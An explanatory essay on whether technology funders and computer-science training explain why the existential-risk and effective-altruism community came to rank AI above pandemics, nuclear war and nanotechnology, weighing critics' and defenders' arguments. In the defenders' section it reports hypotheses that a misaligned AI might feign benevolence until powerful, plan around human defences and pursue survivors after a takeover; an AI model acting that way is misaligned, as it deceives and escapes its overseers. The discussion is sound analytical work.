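# Did technology money and computer-science founders put AI first among existential risks?

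## The organisations, the people and the ranking to be explained

An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished such threats from lesser disasters by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each person. A world war fought with conventional weapons would affect almost everyone, but humanity could recover, so Bostrom did not count it as one. An all-out nuclear war might qualify. So might a disaster with many survivors, if civilisation never recovered or a permanent tyranny took hold. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" also includes some disasters from which humanity would recover.

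Since about 2000, a small community of researchers, donors and volunteers has studied these threats. By 2020 its leading members ranked advanced artificial intelligence (AI) above engineered pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology (in this literature, building machines at the scale of molecules, some of them able to copy themselves). Below, "AI's primacy" means this ranking, whether in estimates of danger or in money and careers.

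Much of the community belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to help others. Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare. Those who work on existential risk usually do so because they accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. They therefore consider extinction far worse than a disaster that kills most people but leaves the rest to rebuild.

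The same reasoning helps to explain why the field has relied on private donors. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Alexander Berger observed that governments and insurers appear to give most of these risks little attention. The benefits of preventing a catastrophe go largely to future generations, who cannot hold any present institution to account. Berger was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

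### Two institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) on 27 July 2000. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose until 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant that the system's goals would stay in line with human interests. Yudkowsky realised at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and from 2006 to 2012 it held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the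 conference in December 2012, and as part of the deal the institute agreed to give up its similar name. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, enough to pay a few people for three years. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that Bostrom wanted recruits who could work where no clear method yet existed. One early recruit was Anders Sandberg. Both men were transhumanists, enthusiastic about radically improving human biology and lifespan. Sandberg later wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he admits is neither unbiased nor complete.

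FHI's first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Alongside it, the institute developed interests in existential risk, emerging technologies and how to think well about very uncertain things. According to Sandberg, AI was already among the risks that most worried the staff, but it was not yet a core part of their research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and its chapter on AI kept growing. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller published in 2014. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

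The Singularity Institute worked on AI from the start, while FHI began with a broad set of questions and moved towards AI. FHI's shift is harder to explain, because its researchers were already considering the other risks when they made it.

The two staffs knew each other well. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and contributed to the essay collection Bostrom co-edited that year. The two groups also shared an audience. In November 2006 FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future, and the forum LessWrong later grew out of it. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason drew a large following to both sites. The sites' readers and writers became known as the rationalist community, and many of them took up his concern with AI.

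### Three rankings

In a 2002 paper, written before FHI existed, Bostrom ranked the risks of sudden extinction, which he called "bangs". He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth.

Bostrom wrote that he had tried to rank the bangs "roughly" by how likely each was to cause extinction, and that he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He gave no figures for the separate risks, but he thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%.

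AI's fourth place also understates its weight in the paper. A "flawed superintelligence" appears again in Bostrom's list of "shrieks", futures in which some advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. He thought shrieks had substantial probability too. He never combined the AI entries across his lists, so we can't tell from the paper where AI would have ranked as a single risk. As a cause of sudden extinction, it ranked below nanotechnology and nuclear war.

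Six years later, participants at the Oxford conference of July 2008 answered an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported their median estimates of the chance of extinction before 2100: 5% from nanotechnology weapons, 5% from superintelligent AI, 4% from all wars together, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear war.

AI had reached joint first place, but only on the question about extinction. For a disaster that killed at least a million people, the median estimate was 10% for AI, against 30% each for an engineered pandemic and nuclear war. For a billion deaths, it was 5% for AI and 10% for each of the others. The participants seem to have thought that AI would probably kill everyone if it killed on a large scale at all, whereas pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors. Someone who shared all their estimates but cared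 mainly about deaths among people now alive could reasonably have worried more about pandemics. AI's place in the ranking therefore depended partly on treating extinction as a separate class of harm, as longtermists do.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, and if some of those meant "zero", the true medians were lower.

In 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and one of the founders of effective altruism, published *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks for general readers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change.

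In Ord's estimates, AI alone ranks first, and nanotechnology no longer has its own entry. MichaelA explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that Ord included it in "other anthropogenic risks", a group that also covers lasting dystopias and hostile aliens and has a combined estimate of 1 in 50.

Ord cautioned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Lowering AI's 1 in 10 by that much gives 1 in 30, his figure for engineered pandemics. AI would still rank far above nuclear war, which he thought a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. MichaelA thought even a factor of three was too confident for such guesses. He also found it unclear whether the 1 in 10 covers only AI systems that seize control for their own ends or also obedient systems used by a malicious owner.

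These three rankings do not make a proper time series. Bostrom ordered causes of extinction without numbers, the conference produced medians for the period to 2100, and Ord gave one person's estimates for every kind of existential catastrophe over a century. The rankings are also far from independent, since they all come from Bostrom or people around him. They are therefore good evidence of what the community believed, but not of whether it was right.

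Even so, the direction is clear enough. AI rose from fourth to joint first and then to first, while nanotechnology fell from first to part of a residual category. Any account of why this community settled on AI should also explain why the community lost interest in nanotechnology, which was just as futuristic and had its own following among technologists.

### First in danger, first in money and careers

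So far "first" has meant first in estimated danger. AI could also be first in the money and careers that people devote to it, and neither ranking implies the other. A donor who wants the next grant to do as much good as possible has to consider how large a danger is, how many others are already working on it and whether anything useful can be done. Berger called these criteria importance, crowdedness and tractability. A donor who applies them may sensibly fund the second-largest danger if it is more neglected or has better projects.

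In early 2015, Open Philanthropy chose its priorities among global catastrophic risks and put biosecurity at the top. Its staff regarded biosecurity as the most threatening risk on their list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", but they ranked AI lower as a place to put money. Biosecurity was complex enough to occupy a full-time specialist, few philanthropists were active in it, and the staff were fairly convinced that preparedness could improve. AI safety had few researchers to fund, and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to it, so the staff could not yet tell what gaps would remain.

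The two senses still differed at the end of the decade. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), from a careers organisation within the movement, gives estimates for 2019 that its author calls extremely rough. Effective altruists gave about $40 million a year to work on AI and $41 million to biosecurity, each roughly a tenth of their giving. Global health received over four times as much as either. Among the most engaged members, however, AI accounted for 18% of the work and biosecurity for 4%. People at a 2020 meeting of the movement's organisers wanted 28% of all money and labour combined to go to AI and 9% to biosecurity.

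By 2020, AI ranked first in the best-known estimates and ahead of biosecurity in careers, but only level with it in funding. The large funding gap is more recent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments for 2025 at $351 million for AI safety and $65 million for biosecurity, with AI on course to pass $1 billion in 2026.

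AI had reached joint first place in the estimates by 2008, before effective altruism had much money to give, so the movement's total giving cannot have put it there. If funding did shape the ranking, the more likely influences are the much smaller sums that kept the Singularity Institute and FHI going in their early years and the kind of people those institutes attracted.

Critics offer a sociological explanation: the community puts AI first because many of its funders and members made their money in software or trained in computing, not because the arguments are strong. Defenders hold that the case for putting AI first is stronger than the case for any other risk, and that donors and recruits came to AI because that case persuaded them.

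## The case that money and membership put AI first

In August 2015, Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote one of the most quoted statements of the sociological explanation. He had just attended EA Global, the movement's conference, on a Google campus in Mountain View, California. His article, extracted by NextBillion as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), opens with an organiser telling the audience that everyone in the room was trying to save the world, but Matthews left worried about how they meant to do it.

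According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he complained that white men from the technology industry dominated the movement and were drawing it away from global poverty towards existential risks such as an AI apocalypse. The "most hyped event" of the weekend was a panel on AI risk with Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

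Matthews made two separate claims about the movement's members. He wrote that its ideas increasingly "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members", which concerns who gains. He also wrote that computer science majors had persuaded one another that research in their own field was "the best way to save the world". This second claim concerns what people find plausible, and it could be true of a programmer with nothing to gain. He began that sentence with "At the risk of overgeneralizing", and *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a reply from later that year, quotes this caveat along with the rest. Matthews retracted the criticism in 2026.

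An anonymous commenter on the edge of the movement made a similar point in a discussion among effective altruists. The commenter found it "convenient" that computers turned out to be one of humanity's biggest problems, and that a movement popular in Silicon Valley told people to take comfortable jobs there and donate to AI risk groups. The commenter suspected that if the fashionable jobs had been in potato farming, some effective altruists would be warning about tubers. The commenter thought the arguments about AI were "not at all transparently wrong", but objected that the community's priorities matched its members' interests suspiciously well and that nobody had explained why.

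The philosopher Amia Srinivasan extended the point to donors in a 2015 review of *Doing Good Better*, a book by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. In a passage quoted in *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, she found the movement's popularity in Silicon Valley unsurprising. She named Peter Thiel of PayPal, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Musk as major funders of research on existential risk.

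### One culture, formed early

Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) gives the charge a longer history, arguing that rationalists, longtermists and believers in the singularity share an "ideology of technological salvation" in which AI either rescues humanity or destroys it. In a favourable review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell traces these ideas to science fiction and analytic philosophy. He concludes that a "monocultural community" has largely captured the debate about AI, and that its members formed their views long before today's AI systems existed.

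Farrell thinks the great majority of them are no more hypocritical than other people, and that ordinary engineers and writers face fewer temptations than founders who need to raise money. He also describes at least one case in which ideas influenced money. By his account, the people who started OpenAI believed the singularity was near and persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley to act. A critic who thinks donors chose the conclusion needs cases in which money influenced ideas.

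In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff describe how such a culture could form, pointing to a shared blog, a core set of writings by Yudkowsky, a taste for quantitative reasoning and a base in the Bay Area, close to the leading AI companies. They report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and hold rationalist culture partly responsible. They also repeat the criticism that only a minority of the staff at FHI and MIRI had backgrounds in technical AI research, which is hard to reconcile with Matthews's remark about computer science majors. If training explains why AI came first, it must be training broader than AI research, such as programming or mathematics.

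Becker suggests why technical training might affect how people rank existential risks. In *More Everything Forever*, a set of critical notes on Becker's book, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez reports Becker's view that nuclear war and climate change are political problems that technology alone will not solve. Programmers may be drawn to a danger that looks like a technical problem, since they can try to design a safe AI system but have no special skill in negotiating an arms treaty. This would help explain why AI outranked nuclear war. It does less to explain why AI outranked engineered pandemics or nanotechnology, which also pose technical problems, though not ones for programmers.

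### Following the money

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt emphasises the role of funding. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she used funders' websites and public donation databases to estimate that effective altruist organisations had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. Her total excluded funding for work on near-term problems such as privacy, fairness and disinformation.

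She then linked the money to two public statements that made extinction from AI a mainstream topic in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, had received nearly 90% of its funds from Musk. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, had received over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy.

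By November 2025 Weiss-Blatt's estimate had passed $1 billion, and she described the network as "inflated" and "top down". In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reports that David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's adviser on AI, went further and argued that "propaganda money" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison is weak evidence, because China and the United States differ in much more than their philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors pay people to study.

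Weiss-Blatt's figures are better evidence, but her count starts in 2014, six years after AI reached joint first place in FHI's survey. The money may have helped AI rank above the other risks after that, and it very probably helped the idea reach newspapers and governments.

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, offer an explanation that begins earlier. In their 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements that they treat as one family: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument that these movements share members, descend from twentieth-century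 eugenics through transhumanism, and promise either utopia or apocalypse.

Gebru and Torres trace the hope and the fear to the same belief in AI's enormous power. They argue that talk of extinction also serves companies' interests, because a company can call itself an AI safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and avoids responsibility for the harm those products do now. They name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Sam Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen as present or former billionaires who have together put tens of billions of dollars into the "bundle".

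The sum must cover far more than work on existential risk from AI, which Weiss-Blatt put at over $1 billion in 2025. The donors listed also include both people who fear AI and people, such as Andreessen, who publicly reject the idea that it could cause extinction. An ideology shared by both camps does not explain why one of them ranked AI first among dangers. Ozy Brennan objects more generally in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asking whether the label tells us anything.

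Transhumanism helps explain why Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky took futuristic technologies seriously when few academics did. But it explains an interest in nanotechnology just as well, and Bostrom ranked nanotechnology above AI in 2002. Something else must explain why AI later ranked higher.

The newest criticism concerns the wealth that AI companies are creating. Pirate Wires' *Meet effective altruism's new kingmakers* (2026) estimates that if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public at high enough prices, well over $100 billion could become available for causes to which shareholders have pledged their equity. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has already had to answer the suspicion that his organisation depends on such wealth. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, according to The Next Web. Fortunes made in 2026 cannot explain a ranking formed by 2020, but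 they give critics a new reason for concern, since people who grew rich by building AI may soon pay for much of the research into its dangers.

### From poverty to existential risk, and from there to AI

Many critics treat two decisions as one. A person who moves from fighting malaria to worrying about AI must decide that existential risk matters more than present poverty, and then that AI is the greatest existential risk. Longtermism supports the first decision but doesn't address whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic.

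Weiss-Blatt also argues, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, that AI was effective altruism's real cause from the beginning. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who found that the movement talked to newcomers about global poverty while its core members pursued an agenda centred on AI and existential risk. She also cites years of forum posts. In 2013, for example, Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism only because it would eventually bring more people into "the actual plot".

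The posts show that several leading members thought poverty was the better cause to present to the public. But most of the posts from 2011 to 2013 are about existential risk as a whole. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that reducing existential risk was far more important than relieving poverty if one took the arguments for it seriously, but he did not rank AI above engineered pathogens. The posts are therefore better evidence of how members came to care about existential risk than of why they ranked AI first.

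Gleiberman's finding is also evidence against the simplest explanation based on money, that Moskovitz's fortune led the movement to favour AI. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. If the movement's core already favoured AI several years earlier, his money was not the reason. A critic who accepts her account has to look for the cause among the founders or their early donors.

Steven Pinker's objection concerns only the choice between poverty and existential risk. Responding to Weiss-Blatt's half-billion-dollar figure, the Harvard psychologist calculated that the same money could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, or one for every $5,000. If the risk from AI is negligible, that is a serious waste. But the same calculation would apply to half a billion dollars spent on nanotechnology, so it doesn't explain why AI came first.

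### How funding can tilt a field without anyone lying

A donor can change what a field believes without asking anyone to say something false. Suppose AI and nanotechnology are equally dangerous, and ten able researchers study each. A donor who understands software better than chemistry funds eight of the AI researchers and two of the nanotechnology researchers. If each funded researcher writes two papers a year, after five years the field has 80 papers on AI and 20 on nanotechnology.

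Even if every paper is honest and careful, a newcomer will find that AI researchers have answered the obvious objections to their arguments, while the case for worrying about nanotechnology still has gaps. If someone then organises a conference and polls the people who have published, four-fifths of them will be AI specialists. Both the literature and the poll will make AI look like the greater danger, so the next donor may reasonably choose AI too.

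This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by the filtering of arguments before they reach us. The filtering can happen at several points, and the first is which groups survive. Governments and insurers mostly neglect these risks, so a group that fails to find a private donor has few other sources of funding. Campos and Schiff write that the AI field began with a "small cohort of private donors". With so few people deciding, one person's taste can determine whether an institute exists, and if a group closes after two years, nobody learns how good its arguments might have become.

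Funding also affects who enters the field. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health to measure how readily established scientists change direction for money. He found that it takes a great deal of money to move scientists even slightly away from their existing topics. This suggests that donors will find it cheaper to support people who already share their interests, or to recruit students who have not yet specialised, than to persuade a biologist to switch to AI.

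The AI safety field has recruited in this way. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, identifies four ways the field's ideas developed and spread: online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this produced a "pipeline of talent" into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

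Money can shape what researchers study once they have jobs. A prize rewards answers to the sponsor's question, and a researcher who needs another grant next year has a reason to choose a topic the funder likes. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI"*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. They are concerned with criticism of the AI industry, so their argument supports the general claim that money can influence research but does not show that anyone suppressed work on other existential risks.

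Outside scrutiny might correct such a tilt, but this community did much of its work away from the usual sources of scrutiny. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In a university department, they would have had to persuade colleagues and referees who did not share their assumptions.

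Publicity is the easiest influence to measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Money can also reach journalists. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which places reporters who cover AI.

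Most of these examples date from the 2010s and 2020s, when the sums were large. They show that funding can tilt a field in these ways, but not that it did so before 2008, when the Singularity Institute and FHI were small. Funding would have had the same effects if donors had backed AI because it really was the greatest danger, so evidence that money helped the idea spread fits both explanations.

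### Three versions of the charge

Critics often move between three claims that need different evidence. The "donor choice" claim is that rich technologists already saw AI as the main risk and paid for people who would agree with them. The "shared training" claim is that the members' background in computing made the danger from AI look more plausible than it was. The "selective funding" claim is that there were decent arguments for several risks, and funding determined which of those arguments researchers developed and other people heard. The table shows what we should expect to find if each claim is true.

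| Version | Timing | Donors' motives | Differences between disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor choice | Researchers turn to AI after a donor arrives or asks them to | Donors favour AI, or stand to gain from the concern, before they hear the community's arguments, and they restrict their grants to it | Small: people of any training follow the money |
| Shared training | Members worry about AI before much money arrives, and the concern grows as more programmers join | Donors from software find AI plausible for the same reasons as members do, with or without anything to gain | Large: members trained in computing rank AI higher than biologists or philosophers who have heard the same arguments |
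| Selective funding | Arguments for several risks exist first, and AI pulls ahead after donors favour it | Any motive will do, including honest persuasion | Small among people who read the same funded literature, larger between them and outsiders |

The claim that donors chose AI as the priority is the most damaging version of the case and the easiest to refute. Evidence against it would include an institute that received unrestricted money for one purpose and moved towards AI on its own initiative, or a donor who gave to the Singularity Institute only after reading Yudkowsky. A donor's investments in AI companies are harder to interpret. Campos and Schiff describe Thiel as MIRI's lead donor and report that he became the first investor in DeepMind, an AI company, after Yudkowsky introduced him to two of its founders. That gave him a financial interest in AI's success, but publicising the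 claim that AI might kill everyone would have been an odd way to protect his investment.

The shared training explanation has to be tested by comparing members of the community with each other. If members who had studied biology ranked AI as high as the programmers did, that would count against it. A gap between members and the general public would not settle the matter, because the two groups differ in many ways besides their degrees. Members have read more about the subject, and they joined partly because they already found it interesting.

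Selective funding is the most defensible version of the argument because it doesn't require anyone to have been greedy, dishonest or unusually gullible. That also makes it the hardest to test, since it is consistent with almost any motive the donors might have had. It does imply that other risks would have ranked higher with comparable support, and biosecurity offers a partial test. In 2019 effective altruists gave it about as much as they gave AI, yet Ord still judged AI three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. A defender of selective funding could answer that AI had already received more attention for a decade, and that one year of equal spending could not make up for this.

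Nanotechnology is harder for all three explanations to account for. If donors chose the order, there should be evidence that early donors preferred AI to nanotechnology before the researchers did. An explanation based on shared training would have to account for why Bostrom, a philosopher, changed his ranking of the risks. If funding was selective, there should be a well-argued case for nanotechnology that went unfunded while AI received money.

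## The case that the arguments put AI first, and a middle view

Defenders of AI's primacy usually begin with what a superintelligence could do. A virus can evolve resistance to a vaccine but cannot learn about next year's vaccine and prepare for it, whereas an AI system whose goals conflict with ours might learn about our defences and plan around them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the Singularity Institute's own short statement of the case, argued that such a system might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since humans could destroy it if they found out too early. A long record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence that the system was safe.

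In these arguments, a system could harm people without hating them, because most goals are easier to reach with more energy and materials, which humans need to live. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that worked closely with Open Philanthropy, gives a well-known example in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) of a factory system that turns the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible.

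Fast AI progress makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that when an AI can do AI research, each improvement helps it find the next, but the easy improvements run out first. They still expected progress to be fast overall, perhaps faster than people could develop safety measures, partly because there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the AI.

Terrorists and hostile states can also anticipate countermeasures, so this argument separates AI more clearly from accidents and natural disasters than from war or a deliberately released pathogen. To rank AI above those last two, a defender has to add that a superintelligence would plan much better than any human enemy.

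Defenders also think an AI catastrophe would be less likely than other catastrophes to leave survivors. A nuclear war ends once the missiles have been fired, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, careful modelling suggests many people would live through even a global nuclear war. A hostile superintelligence, by contrast, could keep looking for survivors. This would explain why participants at the 2008 Oxford conference thought AI was less likely than a pandemic to kill a million people but more likely to kill everyone.

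Many forecasters are unconvinced. The same article quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who thought the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone would be difficult. A Scientific American article offers a similar hypothesis, that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. Defenders of the arguments for AI risk can accept some of this, because permanent control by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe even if a few million people survived.

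AI is also unusual in how much it could change the other risks, as Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Superintelligence*, he added that it could virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes and reduce many man-made ones. Yudkowsky (2008), writing in a collection Bostrom co-edited, warned that people who underestimated AI might overlook their best hope of surviving the other dangers.

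AI might also make those dangers worse. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main problem is the power a superintelligence would give to whoever used it, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. AI's high ranking may therefore depend partly on how people classify risks. A plague designed with AI's help could count under AI or under engineered pandemics, and the total danger would be the same either way.

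Bostrom already knew the argument about other risks when he placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, so the argument alone did not put AI first. In 2002 he even concluded from it that getting superintelligence early would be good. The argument is a strong reason to study AI, but people cannot use it to estimate how likely AI is to go wrong.

### Progress and neglect

Nanotechnology may have fallen in the ranking simply because it stalled. Nobody has built the self-replicating machines that Bostrom feared, and people tend to lose interest in a danger that seems no nearer after twenty years.

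AI advanced quickly after 2012 through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls that even most computer scientists did not expect it to succeed so fast. Deep learning may explain why AI came to rank above the other risks, but not why it was already tied for first in 2008.

Few other funders supported AI safety, which made it attractive to donors looking for neglected problems. GiveWell reported in 2015 that MIRI and FHI each had about $1 million a year. By contrast, Bostrom had written in 2002 that the literature on preventing nuclear war was vast and that he had nothing to add to it.

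### "Can't win"

None of this directly addresses Matthews's charge that computer science majors had persuaded one another. Ryan Carey replied to the charge the same month in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015). He complained that people who worry about AI "can't win" because critics dismiss them as ignorant if they are not computer scientists and as self-serving if they are.

Carey described the community as a healthy mixture and gave three examples. Yudkowsky had set out to build AI and then turned to making it safe. Bostrom was a philosopher who came to think the problem important. Stuart Russell, already a professor of AI, took the worry seriously only after a sabbatical gave him time to consider it. These histories are hard to reconcile with the idea that all three were promoting their own field, but they don't explain why hundreds of less famous people joined.

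A commenter under Carey's post added that many people had moved into computer science because they were worried about AI. If so, a critic who counts the programmers in the community may have cause and effect backwards. The commenter also objected to a double standard, since many campaigners against poverty or animal cruelty began with the cause they now promote, and critics could call them self-serving too.

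Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference Matthews attended, extended the argument in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015). He asked readers to imagine that chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors had been the first to worry about AI. They would have no obvious bias, he argued, but hardly anyone would find their concern more persuasive than computer scientists'. A critic who ignores experts because they have a stake in the answer, and everyone else because they lack knowledge, can never learn from anyone's judgement.

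The critic can point to people who understand computing well and would gain nothing from public fear of AI. Their opinions should carry more weight than those of either group in Wiblin's example. Wiblin wrote that the first people to accept the argument were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had been "relatively resistant". His account is evidence against Matthews's version of the charge, but it is also a problem for the defence, because it means that many of the best-informed people took longer to find the argument convincing.

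Wiblin also denied that the belief was flattering. In the early days, most people who held it, including him, did not think they were qualified to help, and many became anxious and despondent. Almost everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had first expected to do good in another way, such as reducing poverty. He concluded that the belief spread because the arguments were hard to rebut.

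Wiblin's account counts against the suggestion that members were looking for a reason to keep doing what they already did. A frightening belief can still attract people, though, since it may make their work feel urgent or give them the sense of knowing something that others have missed. Jeff Kaufman thought the people worried about AI were wrong, but in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* he accepted that some of them had reached their view by carefully considering the research on different causes.

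Another participant answered the commenter who had joked about potato farming, writing that AI risk would be an odd thing for an AI researcher to invent. Someone who wanted to believe that ordinary AI research was the best way to improve the world could hardly pick a worse theory, because it implies that faster progress in AI brings the catastrophe closer. It would not guarantee them a better job either, since AI safety research often requires skills that are unusual in the field. A commenter on Wiblin's post thought that publicity about the danger would hurt many people in the technology industry.

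This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI researchers invented the danger to glorify their own work. It is weaker for people who work in AI safety, whose jobs do depend on others taking the danger seriously. It also does not answer Gebru and Torres's claim that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. A sceptic in the same discussion observed that the community's policies seemed designed to make AI work without backfiring. If the community mainly wants to build AI safely, its theory counts against less of ordinary AI research than the reply assumes.

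### Tiny probabilities

In his 2015 article, Matthews also objected to the mathematics of existential risk. As quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, he started from Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain about 10⁵⁴ years of human life, which would require people to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains in computers.

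With a number that large, almost any effort to prevent extinction appears worthwhile. If Bostrom's figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰, the expected benefit is still a trillion (10¹²) years of life, more than everyone now alive can expect to live in total. Researchers at MIRI named this kind of reasoning "Pascal's Mugging" and regarded it as a mistake. If the case for putting AI first depended on it, the community would have needed almost no evidence that AI was dangerous.

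Rob Bensinger denied that it did. In MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism*, published later that August, he wrote that MIRI considered a catastrophe from misaligned AI highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it. He said MIRI would turn to other urgent problems if such a catastrophe were very unlikely. He also thought it was avoidable, because researchers could still make safety one of the field's main aims.

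Bensinger quoted a 2013 comment in which Yudkowsky rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts. Yudkowsky reasoned that if one technology had only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, some other technology would have a larger chance, and people should worry about that one instead. Humanity would lose an equally large future whether AI or a pathogen caused its extinction, so the case for ranking AI first has to depend on the probability of each catastrophe and the prospects of changing it.

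Some of the confusion came from the conference panel, where Bostrom told the audience that people had a "low" probability of making a difference. Matthews and others took this to mean that the danger itself was improbable. When Bensinger asked, Bostrom explained that he meant the chance that any one listener would save the world, and he compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential campaign. Few people think campaigning is absurd, even though one volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, according to an estimate by Wiblin that Carey quoted.

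However, a commenter under Carey's post who had been at the conference confirmed that people there did use the argument Matthews criticised. Another commenter wanted evidence for three claims: that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, that this would probably be bad for humanity, and that people could do something about it now. The commenter had seen good arguments for the second but far fewer for the others.

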